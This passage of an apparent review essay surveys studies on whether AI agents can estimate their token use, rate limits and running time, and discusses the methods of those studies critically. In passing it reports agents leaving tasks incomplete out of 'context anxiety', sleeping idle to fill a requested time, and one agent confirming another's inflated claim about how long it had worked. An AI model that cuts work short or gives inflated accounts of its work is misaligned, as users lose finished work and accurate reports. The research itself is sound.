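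| A call times out after 18 seconds, and each record takes 4 | Requests for five or more records fail | Fetching at most four records per call |

The 60-second rule works like the limiter in *OpenPort Protocol* (2026), a specification for agents' access to tools. The limiter accepts a request only if the number it accepted in the preceding window is below the limit. If the agent fetches one record every two seconds, its first ten calls succeed and the eleventh, at 20 seconds, fails. Later calls also fail until the first call is more than 60 seconds old.

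The agent can't work out which rule it faces from one rejection. Ten successful calls followed by a failure could mean a limit of ten calls a minute, ten an hour or ten in total, or a random fault. To find out which, the agent has to retry after waits of different lengths, so the run must be long enough for these retries.

A second job in the same run, under the same rule, would show whether the agent had learned the limit. An agent that has worked out the 60-second limit can fetch five records per call and finish in eight calls without an error. An agent that only reacts to errors will get one on its eleventh call again.

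Some agents might fetch records in batches out of habit and pass by luck. Halving the limit to five calls without notice would catch them, because the sixth call would fail and they would have to adjust. It would also test how agents handle a shrinking quota. As a further control, the experimenter could replay the failures from one run at the same times in another, whatever the second agent does. Slowing down wouldn't prevent these failures, so an agent that tracks whether its own calls cause them should eventually stop slowing down.

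## Testing whether an agent knows how many tokens it needs and has left

An experimenter can also stop an agent partway through a task and ask how many more tokens it needs or how many it has left. Most researchers who have done this asked about the tokens needed. Few have asked about the tokens left, and the best-known report on that is a company's blog post.

### Asking for a range at every turn

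Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe the most careful procedure in *BAGEN* (short for "budget-aware agent"). They first let an agent do a task without a token limit, and save the conversation and the number of tokens each turn uses. Then they cut the conversation off after the first turn and give it to the same model as its own conversation so far, along with a token cap and a summary of the tokens used. The model must estimate a range for how many more tokens the task will take, or answer "impossible" if it doesn't expect to finish within the cap. They repeat this for every turn except the last, and compare each answer with the number of tokens the agent used after that point.

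Lin and colleagues question the agent in a replay of a recorded run. They decided against asking it while it works, which would be simpler, because answering takes tokens and would add to the token count the agent is trying to predict. An estimate in the transcript might also change what the agent does next, for example by making it hurry. In a replay, the experimenter can ask any number of questions without changing the recorded run.

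Lin and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a question about which college the author of *The Hobbit* attended. The agent spends 420 tokens on one search, 390 on a second and 180 on its answer, a total of 990 under a cap of 1,400. The last column applies their scoring formula to each range:

| Point in the run | Used so far | Model's range | True remaining need | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
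| Start | 0 | 700 to 1,200 | 990 | 0.49 |
| After the first search | 420 | 450 to 700 | 570 | 0.56 |
| After the second search | 810 | 120 to 250 | 180 | 0.28 |

The score is coverage × max(0, 1 − width/R), where R is the true remaining need. Coverage is 1 if the range contains R and 0 if it doesn't. The last range contains R = 180 and is 130 tokens wide, so it scores 1 − 130/180, or about 0.28. An exact guess scores 1. A range at least as wide as R scores 0 even if it contains R, and so does "impossible" on a run that later succeeds. The score excludes runs that fail.

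The last range gets the lowest score of the three, although its midpoint is only 5 tokens off. R shrinks as the end approaches, so a range of the same width lowers the score more.

The formula also rewards leaving out plausible values. Suppose a model can tell only that it needs between 100 and 300 more tokens, with every value equally likely. The range 100 to 300 is always right but scores 0.09 on average, while 200 to 300 is wrong half the time and averages 0.30. A model trained on this score should therefore learn to miss about half the time in such a case. The prompt also specifies no confidence level, only that the range should be as tight as possible while still covering the true value, so a low hit rate doesn't by itself show that a model is overconfident.

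### What five models answered

Lin and colleagues tested five models in four environments. In Sokoban, a puzzle game, the agent pushes boxes onto targets. In Search-R1 it answers questions that take several searches, and in SWE-bench it fixes real software issues from GitHub. In Warehouse it runs a supply business and has to predict money, weeks and storage space instead of tokens. The table shows how often a model's predicted range contained the true value on successful runs. The number in brackets is the share of tasks the model completed. Warehouse has no success rate of its own.

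| Model | SWE-bench | Search-R1 | Sokoban | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 30% (72%) | 23% (76%) | 46% (56%) | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22% (69%) | 37% (71%) | 45% (52%) | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23% (69%) | 21% (54%) | 9% (39%) | 50% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 44% (58%) | 21% (68%) | 36% (35%) | 25% |
| Qwen3 235B | 7% (33%) | 0% (35%) | 11% (7%) | 17% |

The model that completed the most tasks was often not the best forecaster. On SWE-bench, GPT-5.2 Instant completed fewer tasks than three of the other models but had by far the best hit rate. Lin and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.35 between task success and budget awareness, but they say in one place that it is for range hits and in another that it is for predictions of success or failure. For range hits, the correlation is about 0.44 across the 15 pairs in the table that have a success rate. With so few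 pairs, the true correlation could be close to zero or quite strong.

Wrong ranges were usually too low. This held for all 20 combinations of model and environment and at every stage of a run, and weaker models tended to be more optimistic than stronger ones. (Forecasts of time err the other way, towards too much.)

The models were also slow to recognise failure. On runs that eventually failed, they predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget, and that share dropped sharply only in the last fifth of the run. Some of this delay may be unavoidable, since a failing run can long look like a slow but successful one. The study doesn't estimate how early a perfect forecaster could have predicted failure.

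Late warnings can still save tokens. If the harness had stopped each run at the model's first "impossible", it would have saved between 28% (Claude Opus 4.7) and 64% (GPT-5.2 Instant) of the tokens spent on failed runs. Task success would have fallen by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

These averages depend heavily on Warehouse. GPT-5.2 Instant would have saved 91% there, but 31% in Sokoban, 20% on SWE-bench and nothing on Search-R1. Lin and colleagues created the Warehouse failures by pairing recorded runs with cash targets or budgets the runs did not meet, and some of the budgets were half of what the run had used. Such failures are probably much easier to spot than a coding run that is slowly going wrong. On SWE-bench the savings ranged from 7% for Qwen3 to 51% for Gemini, with 18 to 40 failed runs per model.

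### Simple extrapolation and training

A simple formula can also estimate how much an agent still needs, by multiplying its average use per turn so far by the number of turns left. If a business has spent $30,000 in 3 of 12 turns, the formula predicts that it will spend another $90,000. Lin and colleagues compared their agents' estimates with this formula's in Warehouse. The agents were usually more accurate for storage space, especially early in a run, but the formula was often just as accurate for money.

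The formula requires the total number of turns, which is fixed in Warehouse. An agent looking for a bug doesn't know how many turns it will take. Lin and colleagues did not run the comparison for tokens, so their results don't show whether the agents' token estimates are better than simple arithmetic.

They also tried to teach the skill to Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, using easy Sokoban puzzles. Training on correct answers raised its accuracy at predicting success or failure from 25.5% to about 90%. A coin flip would get 50% on this test, so part of the gain probably came from learning to answer in the required form. The ranges improved less, containing the true value 10.5% of the time before training and 47% after further reinforcement learning.

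Lin and colleagues conclude that the model lacks the reasoning needed to give precise ranges. The scoring formula may be part of the explanation, because the reinforcement learning used a version of it as the reward. The trained model with the highest reward had a hit rate of only 28%, while models trained to give ranges of plus or minus 1,000 tokens had hit rates of about 90% or more but scored poorly. The 47% result therefore reflects one balance between accuracy and range width. Other trained models reached 57% on Search-R1 and 78% on costs in Warehouse.

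When Lin and colleagues moved trained models to a different task, the models kept only 17% to 36% of their reward. This is consistent with the models having learned how many tokens a typical puzzle takes. If they had learned to judge their own token use in general, more of the skill should have carried over.

### What the prompt gives away

The agents in these tests don't have to track their own token use, because the prompt includes the cap and the tokens used in each turn. In the *Hobbit* example, the agent has 1,400 − 810 = 590 tokens left after the second search, more than three times the 180 it still needs. The range it gives is an estimate of the 180, not the 590, which it could work out by subtraction. Only the answer "impossible" depends on the cap, and even then the model is given the cap and the amount used. A model could therefore get a perfect score and still not know how many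 tokens it has left in a harness that doesn't provide those figures.

An experimenter could make the test more informative by replaying the same record with a cap of 900 tokens and asking separately how many more tokens the agent needs and whether it will finish. Only 90 tokens would remain after the second search, so the agent should now predict that it won't finish, but its estimate of the tokens it needs should stay near 180. If that estimate drops to fit under the cap, the agent isn't estimating what it needs separately from what it has left.

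The 180 is also a problem because the recorded agent worked without a limit and had no reason to save tokens. Under a real cap, it might have skipped the second search or written a shorter answer, so an "impossible" that is correct for the recorded run could be wrong for an agent that tries to save tokens.

### Forecasts before the work starts

In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked models to forecast their token use at the start of a task, when there was no record of use to give them. Eight models, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to GPT-5.2, attempted each of 500 SWE-bench tasks four times. In separate sessions, each model could inspect the code and run commands, but had to produce a token estimate, broken down by stage, instead of a fix.

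The highest correlation between forecast and actual use was 0.39, for Claude Sonnet 4.5's output tokens, so those forecasts accounted for about 15% of the variation between tasks. Every model tended to guess too low, most of all for input tokens, where guesses stayed low even when actual use reached the millions.

Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 spent more than twice as much on forecasting a task's token use as on doing the task. Sonnet 4.5 spent about a third as much on the forecast as on the task, and GPT-5.2 spent less than 6% as much.

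Input tokens are hard to predict because the harness sends the whole history again with every call. Suppose each call adds 5,000 tokens to the history. After ten calls the agent has produced or read 50,000 new tokens, but the model has processed 275,000 tokens of input. After twenty calls the figures are 100,000 and 1,050,000. An agent that expects ten calls and makes twenty is off by a factor of two in new tokens and nearly four in total input. Lin and colleagues count only new tokens, while Bai and colleagues count the history every time, so their errors aren't comparable. The context window holds each token once, but a spending cap has to cover every repetition, usually at a discount for cached text.

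Random variation between runs limits how accurate any forecast can be. Across four runs of the same model on the same task, the highest token count was on average about twice the lowest, and in extreme cases 30 times the lowest. A range predicted at the start of a coding task would therefore have to be very wide to be well calibrated.

The ranges that agents give are too narrow even when the prompt specifies a confidence level. *TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) asked agents for ranges that should contain the true value 90% of the time, on 48 tasks with repeated runs. The ranges contained it 52.7% of the time at the start of a task and 77.0% midway through a run. This is better evidence of overconfidence than the hit rates of Lin and colleagues, because the prompt gave these agents a target hit rate.

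Ouyang and colleagues also compared the agents with a crude baseline that always predicts the median of past runs. Averaged over four kinds of forecast, from a whole task down to a single call, GPT-5.4's errors were 6% smaller than the baseline's on coding tasks and 9% smaller on search questions. Qwen3.8-27B's errors were 18% and 16% smaller, respectively.

Their own predictor is a separate statistical model that does not query the agent. Before a coding task began, its average error was 144,000 tokens, slightly below GPT-5.4's 152,000. Midway through, its error was 80,000 and GPT-5.4's was 126,000. The predictor had learned from many past runs that GPT-5.4 had not seen, but it also used information from the current run, such as the number of plan items left and the number of calls without progress. Much of that information was presumably in GPT-5.4's own transcript, but GPT-5.4 seems to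 have made little use of it.

### Estimating what has gone and what is left

*Context Language Models* (Shao, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a paper on models that edit their own context, tested as a side question whether models can tell how many tokens they have already used. The researchers gave three models 50 inputs of different lengths and asked how many tokens the context held. GPT-5.4 came closest, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 tended to guess too low. For longer inputs, the models often repeated certain figures, such as 6,200, 9,800 or 10,400 tokens, which the researchers suspect the models picked up in training.

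Including a correct token count in the input improved the guesses, and it helped more the closer it was to the question. So a model can do reasonably well by starting from the latest count it has read and adding a rough estimate of the tokens since then.

A model that knows its limit but underestimates how much it has used will overestimate how much it has left. The best-known observation about remaining allowance is of the opposite error. Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) reports that the model, running in the company's coding agent Devin, consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left and was "very precise about these wrong estimates". It also describes what Cognition called "context anxiety", in which the model took shortcuts or left tasks incomplete as it neared the estimated end of its context window, even with plenty of room left.

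Instructions at the start of the prompt weren't enough to stop it, so Cognition's engineers repeated them at the end. Another fix was to switch on a test version of the model with a million-token window but cap actual use at 200,000 tokens, after which the model behaved normally.

This is close to a proper experiment, because only the nominal window changed and the real cap stayed the same. An agent that wraps up out of habit after a certain number of tokens would have done so in both cases. Sonnet 4.5 did not, so its behaviour depended on the nominal window as well as on how many tokens it had used.

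Cognition's post doesn't explain how the model found out about the larger window. The model may have read a larger total in Anthropic's automatic counter. But a model that could see a correct counter should not have given wrong figures for how many tokens it had left, and the post doesn't explain that either. It also omits the number of runs, the size of the errors and the rate of unfinished tasks. The post is a credible report from engineers who watched the model closely, but nobody outside the company could check it from what they published.

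The fix also has a drawback. An agent that works as if it had a million-token window won't save its work before it reaches the real cap of 200,000 tokens, so the harness has to compact the conversation before then.

### The study of "context anxiety"

Cognition's phrase became the subject of a paper at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context*, gave six models the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a stack of n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves. The models had to write out every move for up to 12 disks, or 4,095 moves. Other models then searched the reasoning for remarks that the answer would be too long to write down. If a model failed and had made such a remark, the researchers attributed the failure to anxiety:

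| Model | Share of failures attributed to anxiety |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.3% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 41.6% |
| o4-mini | 19.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.1% |

Sonnet 4.5, the model that had prompted the term, ranks near the bottom. The study probably measures something different from what Cognition saw. Cognition's agent was far into long jobs and underestimated how many tokens it had left. The models in the study faced a single question, and the researchers' explanation is that they overestimated how many tokens they needed. Either error might lead an agent to give up early.

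The evidence for that explanation comes from showing each model its finished answer and asking how many tokens it contained. The estimates were about 24% too high when the reasoning contained an anxious remark and 19% too low when it didn't. But estimating the tokens in a finished text is different from predicting how many a task will take. A model that has given up has also written a shorter answer, which might by itself affect how far off its estimate is. The researchers neither told the models their limit nor varied it, so the study can't show how the models would respond to a different one.

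Some of the remarks were also correct. Igbinedion and colleagues chose their puzzles to fit within every model's output limit, but by their own figures a move takes about 25 tokens on Claude models. The answer for 12 disks therefore takes about 102,000 tokens, which exceeds the cap of 64,000. On DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking, it takes about 53,000 of the 60,000 tokens allowed, which leaves little for reasoning. The answer for 10 disks fits comfortably on all six models.

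A second task, finding the shortest path through a grid, avoids this problem because the longest answers should be only a few dozen short lines. Anxious remarks were associated with lower accuracy on this task too. However, correct answers with such remarks were shorter than correct answers without them, whereas in the Tower of Hanoi they were 54% longer.

The models that searched for remarks were not very reliable either. In a sample of 50 texts that people had also labelled, the models marked 21% of the texts that people considered free of anxiety as anxious. At that rate, false positives could in principle account for the entire 10.7% for Sonnet 4.5.

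Igbinedion and colleagues then trained a small open model, GPT-OSS-20B, on correct solutions without anxious remarks about length. On puzzles with seven disks, the rate of such remarks fell from 0.63 to 0.34, but accuracy rose only from one puzzle in 30 to two. The worry about length was plainly wrong, since a seven-disk answer takes roughly 1,700 tokens. But at least for this model, most of the failures that came with anxious remarks seem to have had another cause.

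It is unclear whether newer models still cut their work short. Sonnet 4.5 is the newest Claude model in either account, and Shao and colleagues tested Sonnet 4.6 only on how well it counts. If the automatic counter triggered the behaviour, the behaviour may have disappeared from Anthropic's strongest current models, which don't get a counter, but it might return when a developer gives them a task budget. Repeating Cognition's comparison would help settle this. An experimenter would give the same model the same jobs with the same real cap but two different nominal windows, and publish how many jobs it finished with each window.

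## Testing whether an agent knows how long it takes

An experimenter can ask an agent about minutes as well as tokens. In a forecasting test, before starting a task, the agent estimates how long it will take. In a recall test, the agent estimates afterwards how long the task took. In a duration-following test, the experimenter gives an instruction such as "work on this for 20 minutes" and records when the agent stops. Only this last test sets a target time, and it also requires the agent to act on what it knows.

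All three tests concern the agent's own running time. The time horizons in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* instead measure how long a human expert needs for the tasks that an agent can complete.

Running time depends on tools as well as on how fast the model writes. *Timely Machine* (2026) defines an agent's total time as the sum, over all steps, of the time spent generating text and the time spent waiting for tools. Suppose an agent writes 6,000 tokens at 100 tokens a second and runs a test suite once. If the suite takes five seconds, the job takes 65 seconds. If the suite takes nine minutes, the job takes ten minutes, though the token count may be the same. Tools' share of the time varies a lot. It was between 54% and 73% for the models in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), but less than 20% in the coding runs described in the blog post *your agents are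 not time aware*.

### Tasks that take seconds

In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, Garikaparthi (2026) gave four models 68 tasks, from writing "hello world" to building a regular-expression engine. Each model estimated how many seconds a task would take it, then did the task. Most tasks took between 1 and 90 seconds. In a second test, the models predicted which of two tasks would take them longer.

| Model | Typical forecast ÷ actual time | Correlation with actual time | Counter-intuitive pairs right, out of 11 |
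|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6.1 | 0.55 | 2 |
| GPT-4o | 3.6 | 0.35 | 6 |
| OLMo3-7B | 0.55 | −0.06 | 5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.78 | 0.18 | 5 |

The two OpenAI models predicted that they would take several times as long as they did, while the two small open models usually underestimated their times. The open models' predictions had no clear relationship to their actual times. This may be partly because the experiment cut off their answers at 2,048 tokens, which would make the longest tasks take about the same time.

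GPT-5's forecasts of how long it would take were typically 7.8 times too long at the lowest reasoning effort and 3.8 times too long at the highest. Garikaparthi's explanation is that the model guesses roughly the time a human would need at every setting. More reasoning makes the model take longer, which brings its actual time closer to those guesses. Forecasts can therefore become more accurate without the model getting better at predicting its own speed.

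Garikaparthi says the same of Qwen3's optional reasoning mode, but that doesn't seem to fit the results. Reasoning made the model write three to five times as many tokens. If its forecasts had stayed the same, the ratio of forecast to actual time would have dropped from 0.78 to around 0.2. It dropped only to 0.59, so the model must have lengthened its forecasts considerably, though not enough to match the extra time.

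The models were almost always right about which task in a random pair would take longer, because one task usually took two to four times as long as the other. Garikaparthi then chose 26 pairs that were harder to judge. In 11 of them, the task with the harder label finished sooner. For example, writing FizzBuzz, labeled "easy", took 4.7 seconds, while swapping two variables, labeled "trivial", took 20.3. GPT-5 got 2 of the 11 right. Random guessing would score that low only 3.3% of the time, and Garikaparthi concludes that the model judges duration by how difficult a task sounds.

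The evidence for that is weak, though it may well be true. In four of the 11 pairs, the two tasks differed by less than a second, and in one of those the listed times are in the opposite order. The other three models scored close to chance. If all four models had been guessing, there would still have been about a one in eight chance that at least one did as badly as GPT-5.

Estimates made after the task were also unreliable. GPT-4o estimated that its typical answer had taken 42 seconds, when it had taken 8. On six tasks with tools, it estimated that runs of about ten minutes had lasted only seconds. But four of its runs lasted between 609 and 616 seconds, and it failed four of the six tasks, so a ten-minute cap probably ended those runs. The model may have spent much of that time waiting for something that its transcript didn't record.

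These models are also old, since GPT-4o came out in 2024 and GPT-5 in 2025. Results from 68 short tasks are also weak evidence about an agent that works for hours.

### Working for a requested time

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko tested newer agents on much longer jobs. Their benchmark, AgentTime, has 222 tasks from 18 existing benchmarks, including exam questions, software repairs, office work and machine-learning research. They ran Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, and GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra in Codex. They removed the tasks' time limits and measured each run with a timer outside the agent's sandbox. The agents could read a clock, but they couldn't see or change that timer.

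In the duration-following test, each task came with an added instruction to work for a full N minutes or hours and to do the task as well as possible. Each agent did each task three times from scratch, usually with requested times that were each four times the last, such as 1.25, 5 and 20 minutes. The longest request for any task was 60 hours. Agents could stop early or continue past the requested time, until a hidden cutoff at twice the task's longest request.

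The deviation factor and the slope measure how well an agent follows such requests. The deviation factor for a run is the runtime divided by the requested time, or the inverse, whichever is larger. An agent's score is the geometric mean of this factor over its runs, and a score of 1 means every run took exactly the requested time. The slope is from a straight line fitted to the logarithm of the runtime against the logarithm of the requested time. If the slope is β, the agent runs 16^β times as long when the requested time is 16 times as long.

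Three invented agents show how the two numbers differ:

| Request | Fixed agent | Doubling agent | Hesitant agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 20 minutes | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| 80 minutes | 20 | 160 | 40 |
| Deviation factor | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Slope | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

The fixed agent ignores the request, while the doubling agent responds to it in exact proportion but is never on time. The deviation factors alone would make them look similar.

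The real agents differed widely. A run counts as on time if it ends within 5% of the request:

| Agent | On time | Early | Late | Deviation factor | Slope within tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 3% | 34% | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39% | 13% | 48% | 1.77 | 0.58 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 4% | 55% | 41% | 2.86 | 0.24 |

The slopes in the table compare runs of the same task. When the requested time was 16 times as long, Astra ran 12.1 times as long, Sol 5.0 times and Fable 1.9 times. Fable mostly took as long as the task needed, overrunning 79% of the shortest requested times and stopping early on 89% of the longest. Pooling all tasks gives Fable a misleadingly high slope of 0.59, because the longer requested times went with harder tasks, which take longer anyway.

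Most of Astra's misses were small overruns on short requests. The on-time band is very narrow for these requests, since 5% of 75 seconds is less than four seconds.

Because Fable and Astra normally run in different harnesses, the researchers swapped the harnesses on 34 tasks. Fable's slope rose from 0.07 to 0.23 in Codex, and Astra's fell from 0.92 to 0.78 in Claude Code. So on these tasks the harness accounts for a difference in slope of about 0.15 and the model for about 0.7. The swap had a larger effect on the share of runs on time, which fell from 61% to 27% for Astra, though some of that drop may come from the different provider that served the swapped runs.

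An agent can finish on time without working until the end. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko read the transcripts of 49 runs in which Astra finished an agentic task on time. Near the end, it was still making progress in 11 runs and re-checking earlier work in 24. In the other 14, it had apparently finished and then explicitly slept until the time was up. Re-checking can be useful, but the extra time seldom improved the result. Each agent scored the same with the longest requested time as with the shortest on nearly two thirds of tasks, and higher on only about a quarter.

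### Why a clock makes the result hard to interpret

An agent with a clock can follow a requested duration without any sense of time. It can note that it started at 14:00, add 20 minutes, and keep checking the clock until 14:20, as a short script could. On one exam question, Fable was asked to take 75 seconds. It had its answer after about 20 seconds, then called the clock repeatedly until the time had passed. We can therefore conclude from Astra's slope of 0.90 that it reads the request and acts on it, but we learn little about whether it estimates time internally.

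Most of the tested models were also good at noticing when they needed a clock. *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (2026) tested agents that resumed a conversation after a pause. Four models with visible reasoning called a clock tool in 93.5% of their replies when the prompt left out the date, and in 17.9% when the prompt supplied it. A fifth model called it in one of 42 replies when the prompt left out the date.

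Ignoring the requested time is weak evidence that an agent doesn't know how long it is taking, because it may know and see no reason to continue. Fable's behaviour fits this. Its slope was 0.77 on open-ended work, where there is always something left to improve. On one optimisation problem, it stopped after 3.6, 12 and 61 minutes when asked to work for 10, 40 and 150. Its slope was 0.16 on everything else, such as exam questions, where the user probably doesn't want the agent to wait 19 minutes after finishing its answer.

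In one transcript, Fable had 75 seconds to answer a hard chemistry question but thought for ten minutes before first checking the time. It wrote that it was pacing itself to stay within the requested window, although it had already taken eight times that long, and it answered after 15 minutes. A usable running estimate of elapsed time should have prevented that mistake. This was one run on one of the hardest questions, but in both harnesses Fable tended to think first and count time from its first clock check.

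A stronger test would give the agent no clock. In one condition of *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026), for example, negotiating agents learn their total time at the start and get no later updates. Even then, an agent could at most estimate the elapsed time from the length of its text and an assumed generation speed, because it can't tell its actual speed from the text.

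Giving an agent the time does not ensure that it makes good decisions. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) tested whether agents fetch information again once it has gone stale. The agents' choices differed from people's preferences even when every message had a timestamp.

### Forecasts of longer jobs

For the forecasting test, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko showed each agent the task in one session and asked how many minutes it would take. In a separate session, the agent did the task without being asked to take a set amount of time.

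| Agent | Forecasts that were too long | Deviation factor | Average forecast ÷ runtime | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 63% | 2.6 | 1.3 | 0.89 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 66% | 2.9 | 1.4 | 1.12 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 3.8 | about 3 | 0.89 |

The slope describes how forecasts grow with actual runtime. Slopes near 1 mean that the agents predicted proportionally longer runtimes for longer jobs, so they had some idea of how demanding each task was. Sol's main problem was that it consistently overestimated runtimes. If Sol had 30 minutes left and a task would take 12, it would typically predict about 36 and might give up on a job it could easily finish.

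Fable made the best forecasts but was by far the worst at following a requested duration. Astra missed requested durations by a factor of only 1.18 but missed its own forecasts by a factor of 2.9. Testing whether an agent can plan around a deadline therefore requires measuring both skills.

Earlier models seemed worse at predicting how long they would take in a preliminary study. On tasks that required rebuilding a program from scratch, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both predicted roughly an hour and a half for almost every task. Opus actually took 85 minutes on average, so its forecasts looked good, while GPT-5.5 took 17.5. The slopes were 0.24 for Opus and 0.19 for GPT-5.5. The difference between earlier and later models isn't clear evidence of progress, because the preliminary study used only one kind of task, and ranking twenty programming jobs by duration is harder than predicting that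 an exam question will take less time than a research project.

In another preliminary study, Opus 5 and Sol forecast the same kind of job from the task text alone, with the documentation, or with a sandbox to try things out in. The extra information didn't make either model consistently more accurate, and Sol's forecasts grew longer with each addition.

Agents tend to overestimate how long they will take, even though they tend to underestimate their token use. A common explanation for the long time forecasts is that models learned durations from text about human work. The blog post *coding agents sense of time* collects examples, such as a project phase that Claude estimated at six to eight hours and finished in about ten minutes. It also suggests that a model never experiences its own speed, so it has nothing to correct the human figures with. People presumably share such cases because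 they are extreme, and the typical overestimates in the table are much smaller.

Fable 5 and Sol expect to finish tasks faster than people would. Across 4,100 sessions, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked the two models how long tasks would take either "you", a frontier AI agent or a skilled human professional. Fable's estimates for the professional were about four times its estimates for itself, and Sol's were about three times. For one very large program, Fable predicted 480 minutes for itself and 240,000 for a human. So the models don't simply repeat human durations, though they may start from them and adjust too little. The study doesn't test that explanation directly.

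### Removing the time cues

Recall looks like the easiest of the three tests, since the agent has its whole transcript to consult. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko took finished runs of 23 tasks and asked each agent how long its run had taken, under five conditions:

- The original session continues, with an added tool that returns the elapsed time.
- The original session continues with its ordinary tools.
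- The original session continues with all tools switched off.
- The model receives a rebuilt transcript of the session and has no tools.
- The model receives the rebuilt transcript without timestamps or other explicit time cues.

With the elapsed-time tool, the answers were almost exact. They changed little over the next three conditions, so the agents did not need to look anything up. Removing the time cues then sharply reduced accuracy. Sol's deviation factor rose fivefold, from 1.07 to 5.4. Astra's and Fable's rose to about 2.6, a 2.5-fold increase for Astra and a 1.9-fold increase for Fable.

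The agents had apparently been using cues in the transcript to estimate much of the elapsed time. Every transcript the researchers examined contained such cues, including test reports ending with "Finished in 2.34s", timestamps in file listings and remarks in the model's own reasoning. An agent that sees one file from 21:41 and a later one from 22:06 can infer that at least 25 minutes have passed. A researcher who left these cues in place might have concluded from Sol's 7% error that it could track time accurately without them.

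Much of the increase comes from short questions, though. Ten of the 23 tasks were exam questions from GPQA, a set of difficult science problems. Without them, the deviation factors in the last condition were 2.0 for Fable, 1.7 for Sol and 1.4 for Astra. On the remaining tasks, which involve many tool calls, the agents could still estimate their runtime to within a factor of about two without explicit cues.

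The last condition also removed the models' reasoning, which the earlier rebuilt transcripts had included. On an exam question, the reasoning makes up nearly the whole run. Without it, only the question and a short answer remain, and these don't show whether the model thought for one minute or ten. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore come from the missing reasoning rather than the missing timestamps.

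The paper is also inconsistent about these runs. According to its introduction, most of the increase came from short questions that agents had padded to a requested time, but according to its description of the method, no duration was requested. If agents had spent minutes waiting, even a perfect estimate from the remaining text would have been too short.

Astra gave no number in 29 of its 46 replies in this condition until the researchers asked again for a best guess. This was sensible, since the transcript contained no evidence to base a number on, but a score based only on the second answer leaves it out. Repeating the experiment with the reasoning left in and only the time cues removed would be more informative.

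### Token count as a stand-in for time

Without timestamps, the length of the transcript is the best evidence an agent has of its runtime. In a preliminary study of 200 runs per harness, the number of visible events in a transcript correlated with runtime at 0.91 in Claude Code and 0.52 in Codex. The agents' own estimates correlated with runtime at 0.86 and 0.48, so counting events would have tracked it slightly better.

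*your agents are not time aware*, an earlier write-up of this project, reports that the estimates still had a correlation of 0.4 with runtime after controlling for transcript length, and takes this as a sign that agents track more than tokens. The later paper says only that the correlations don't establish whether the estimates add anything. The transcripts in that study presumably also contained timestamps, which could explain the remaining correlation without any internal sense of time.

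In *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025) proposed the "token-time hypothesis" that models treat tokens as units of time, so that elapsed time equals the number of tokens multiplied by the seconds per token. They showed six open models 300 pairs of chatbot responses of very different lengths and asked which response had taken longer to generate. Some prompts also included token counts or timestamps. When the timestamps contradicted the lengths, the timestamps determined the correct answer.

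| Information in the prompt | Small models | Large models | Reasoning models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two texts | 67–80% | 84–91% | 88–92% |
| Texts and token counts | 93–99% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Texts and matching timestamps | 77–81% | 93–97% | 99% |
| Texts and contradictory timestamps | 27–48% | 74–83% | 98–99% |
| Texts, contradictory timestamps and token counts | 13–16% | 40–49% | 94–99% |

In the last row, the small models judged time by length, usually choosing the longer text as the one that had taken more time even though the timestamps showed that it had taken less. The reasoning models nearly always worked out the answer from the timestamps.

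Wang and colleagues' experiment supports a weaker claim than their conclusion that language models can perceive the passage of time. The prompts without timestamps stated that the same model had written both responses at a constant speed, so the model being tested only had to judge which text was longer. To say how long its own run has taken, a model also has to know how many seconds it takes per token, which the text doesn't contain. This is the hardest part of the problem, and the comparison avoids it because the seconds per token cancel out when both texts are written at the same speed.

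Their second experiment added urgent phrases, such as "I'm in a big hurry right now", to 2,017 questions. Answers became 5.5% shorter on average on the hardest set of questions and 10.6% shorter on the easiest, with almost no loss of accuracy. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that models may simply have learned from their training text to associate "quick" with "brief", and the experiment doesn't rule that out.

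In the third experiment, a game called BombRush, an agent crosses a grid to reach a bomb before it explodes. Each token of reasoning takes simulated time off a 300-second countdown. The game shows the remaining time at each step, so the agent never has to keep track of it. Llama-3.3-70B and QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, wrote less per step as the countdown ran down, while their output stayed steady in a version without a countdown. But all four models that played wrote more per step on average with the countdown than without it. The time pressure was also mild, since successful runs typically ended with more than half the time left.

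Token counts don't help when an agent waits without writing anything. The earlier AgentTime write-up looked at AI Village, a project where several agents work together on computers, and found that agents reported durations accurately when timestamps were present. Across 6,070 pauses in which agents chose to stay idle, the typical error more than doubled. Agents also copied each other's estimates. After one agent gave an estimate, the next agent's guess was within 2 minutes of it, compared with 19 minutes in matched cases. In one exchange, an agent claimed "80+ minutes" of work when 74 had passed, and a second agent confirmed the figure within 25 seconds.

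## Testing whether an agent keeps to a stated token or tool-call budget

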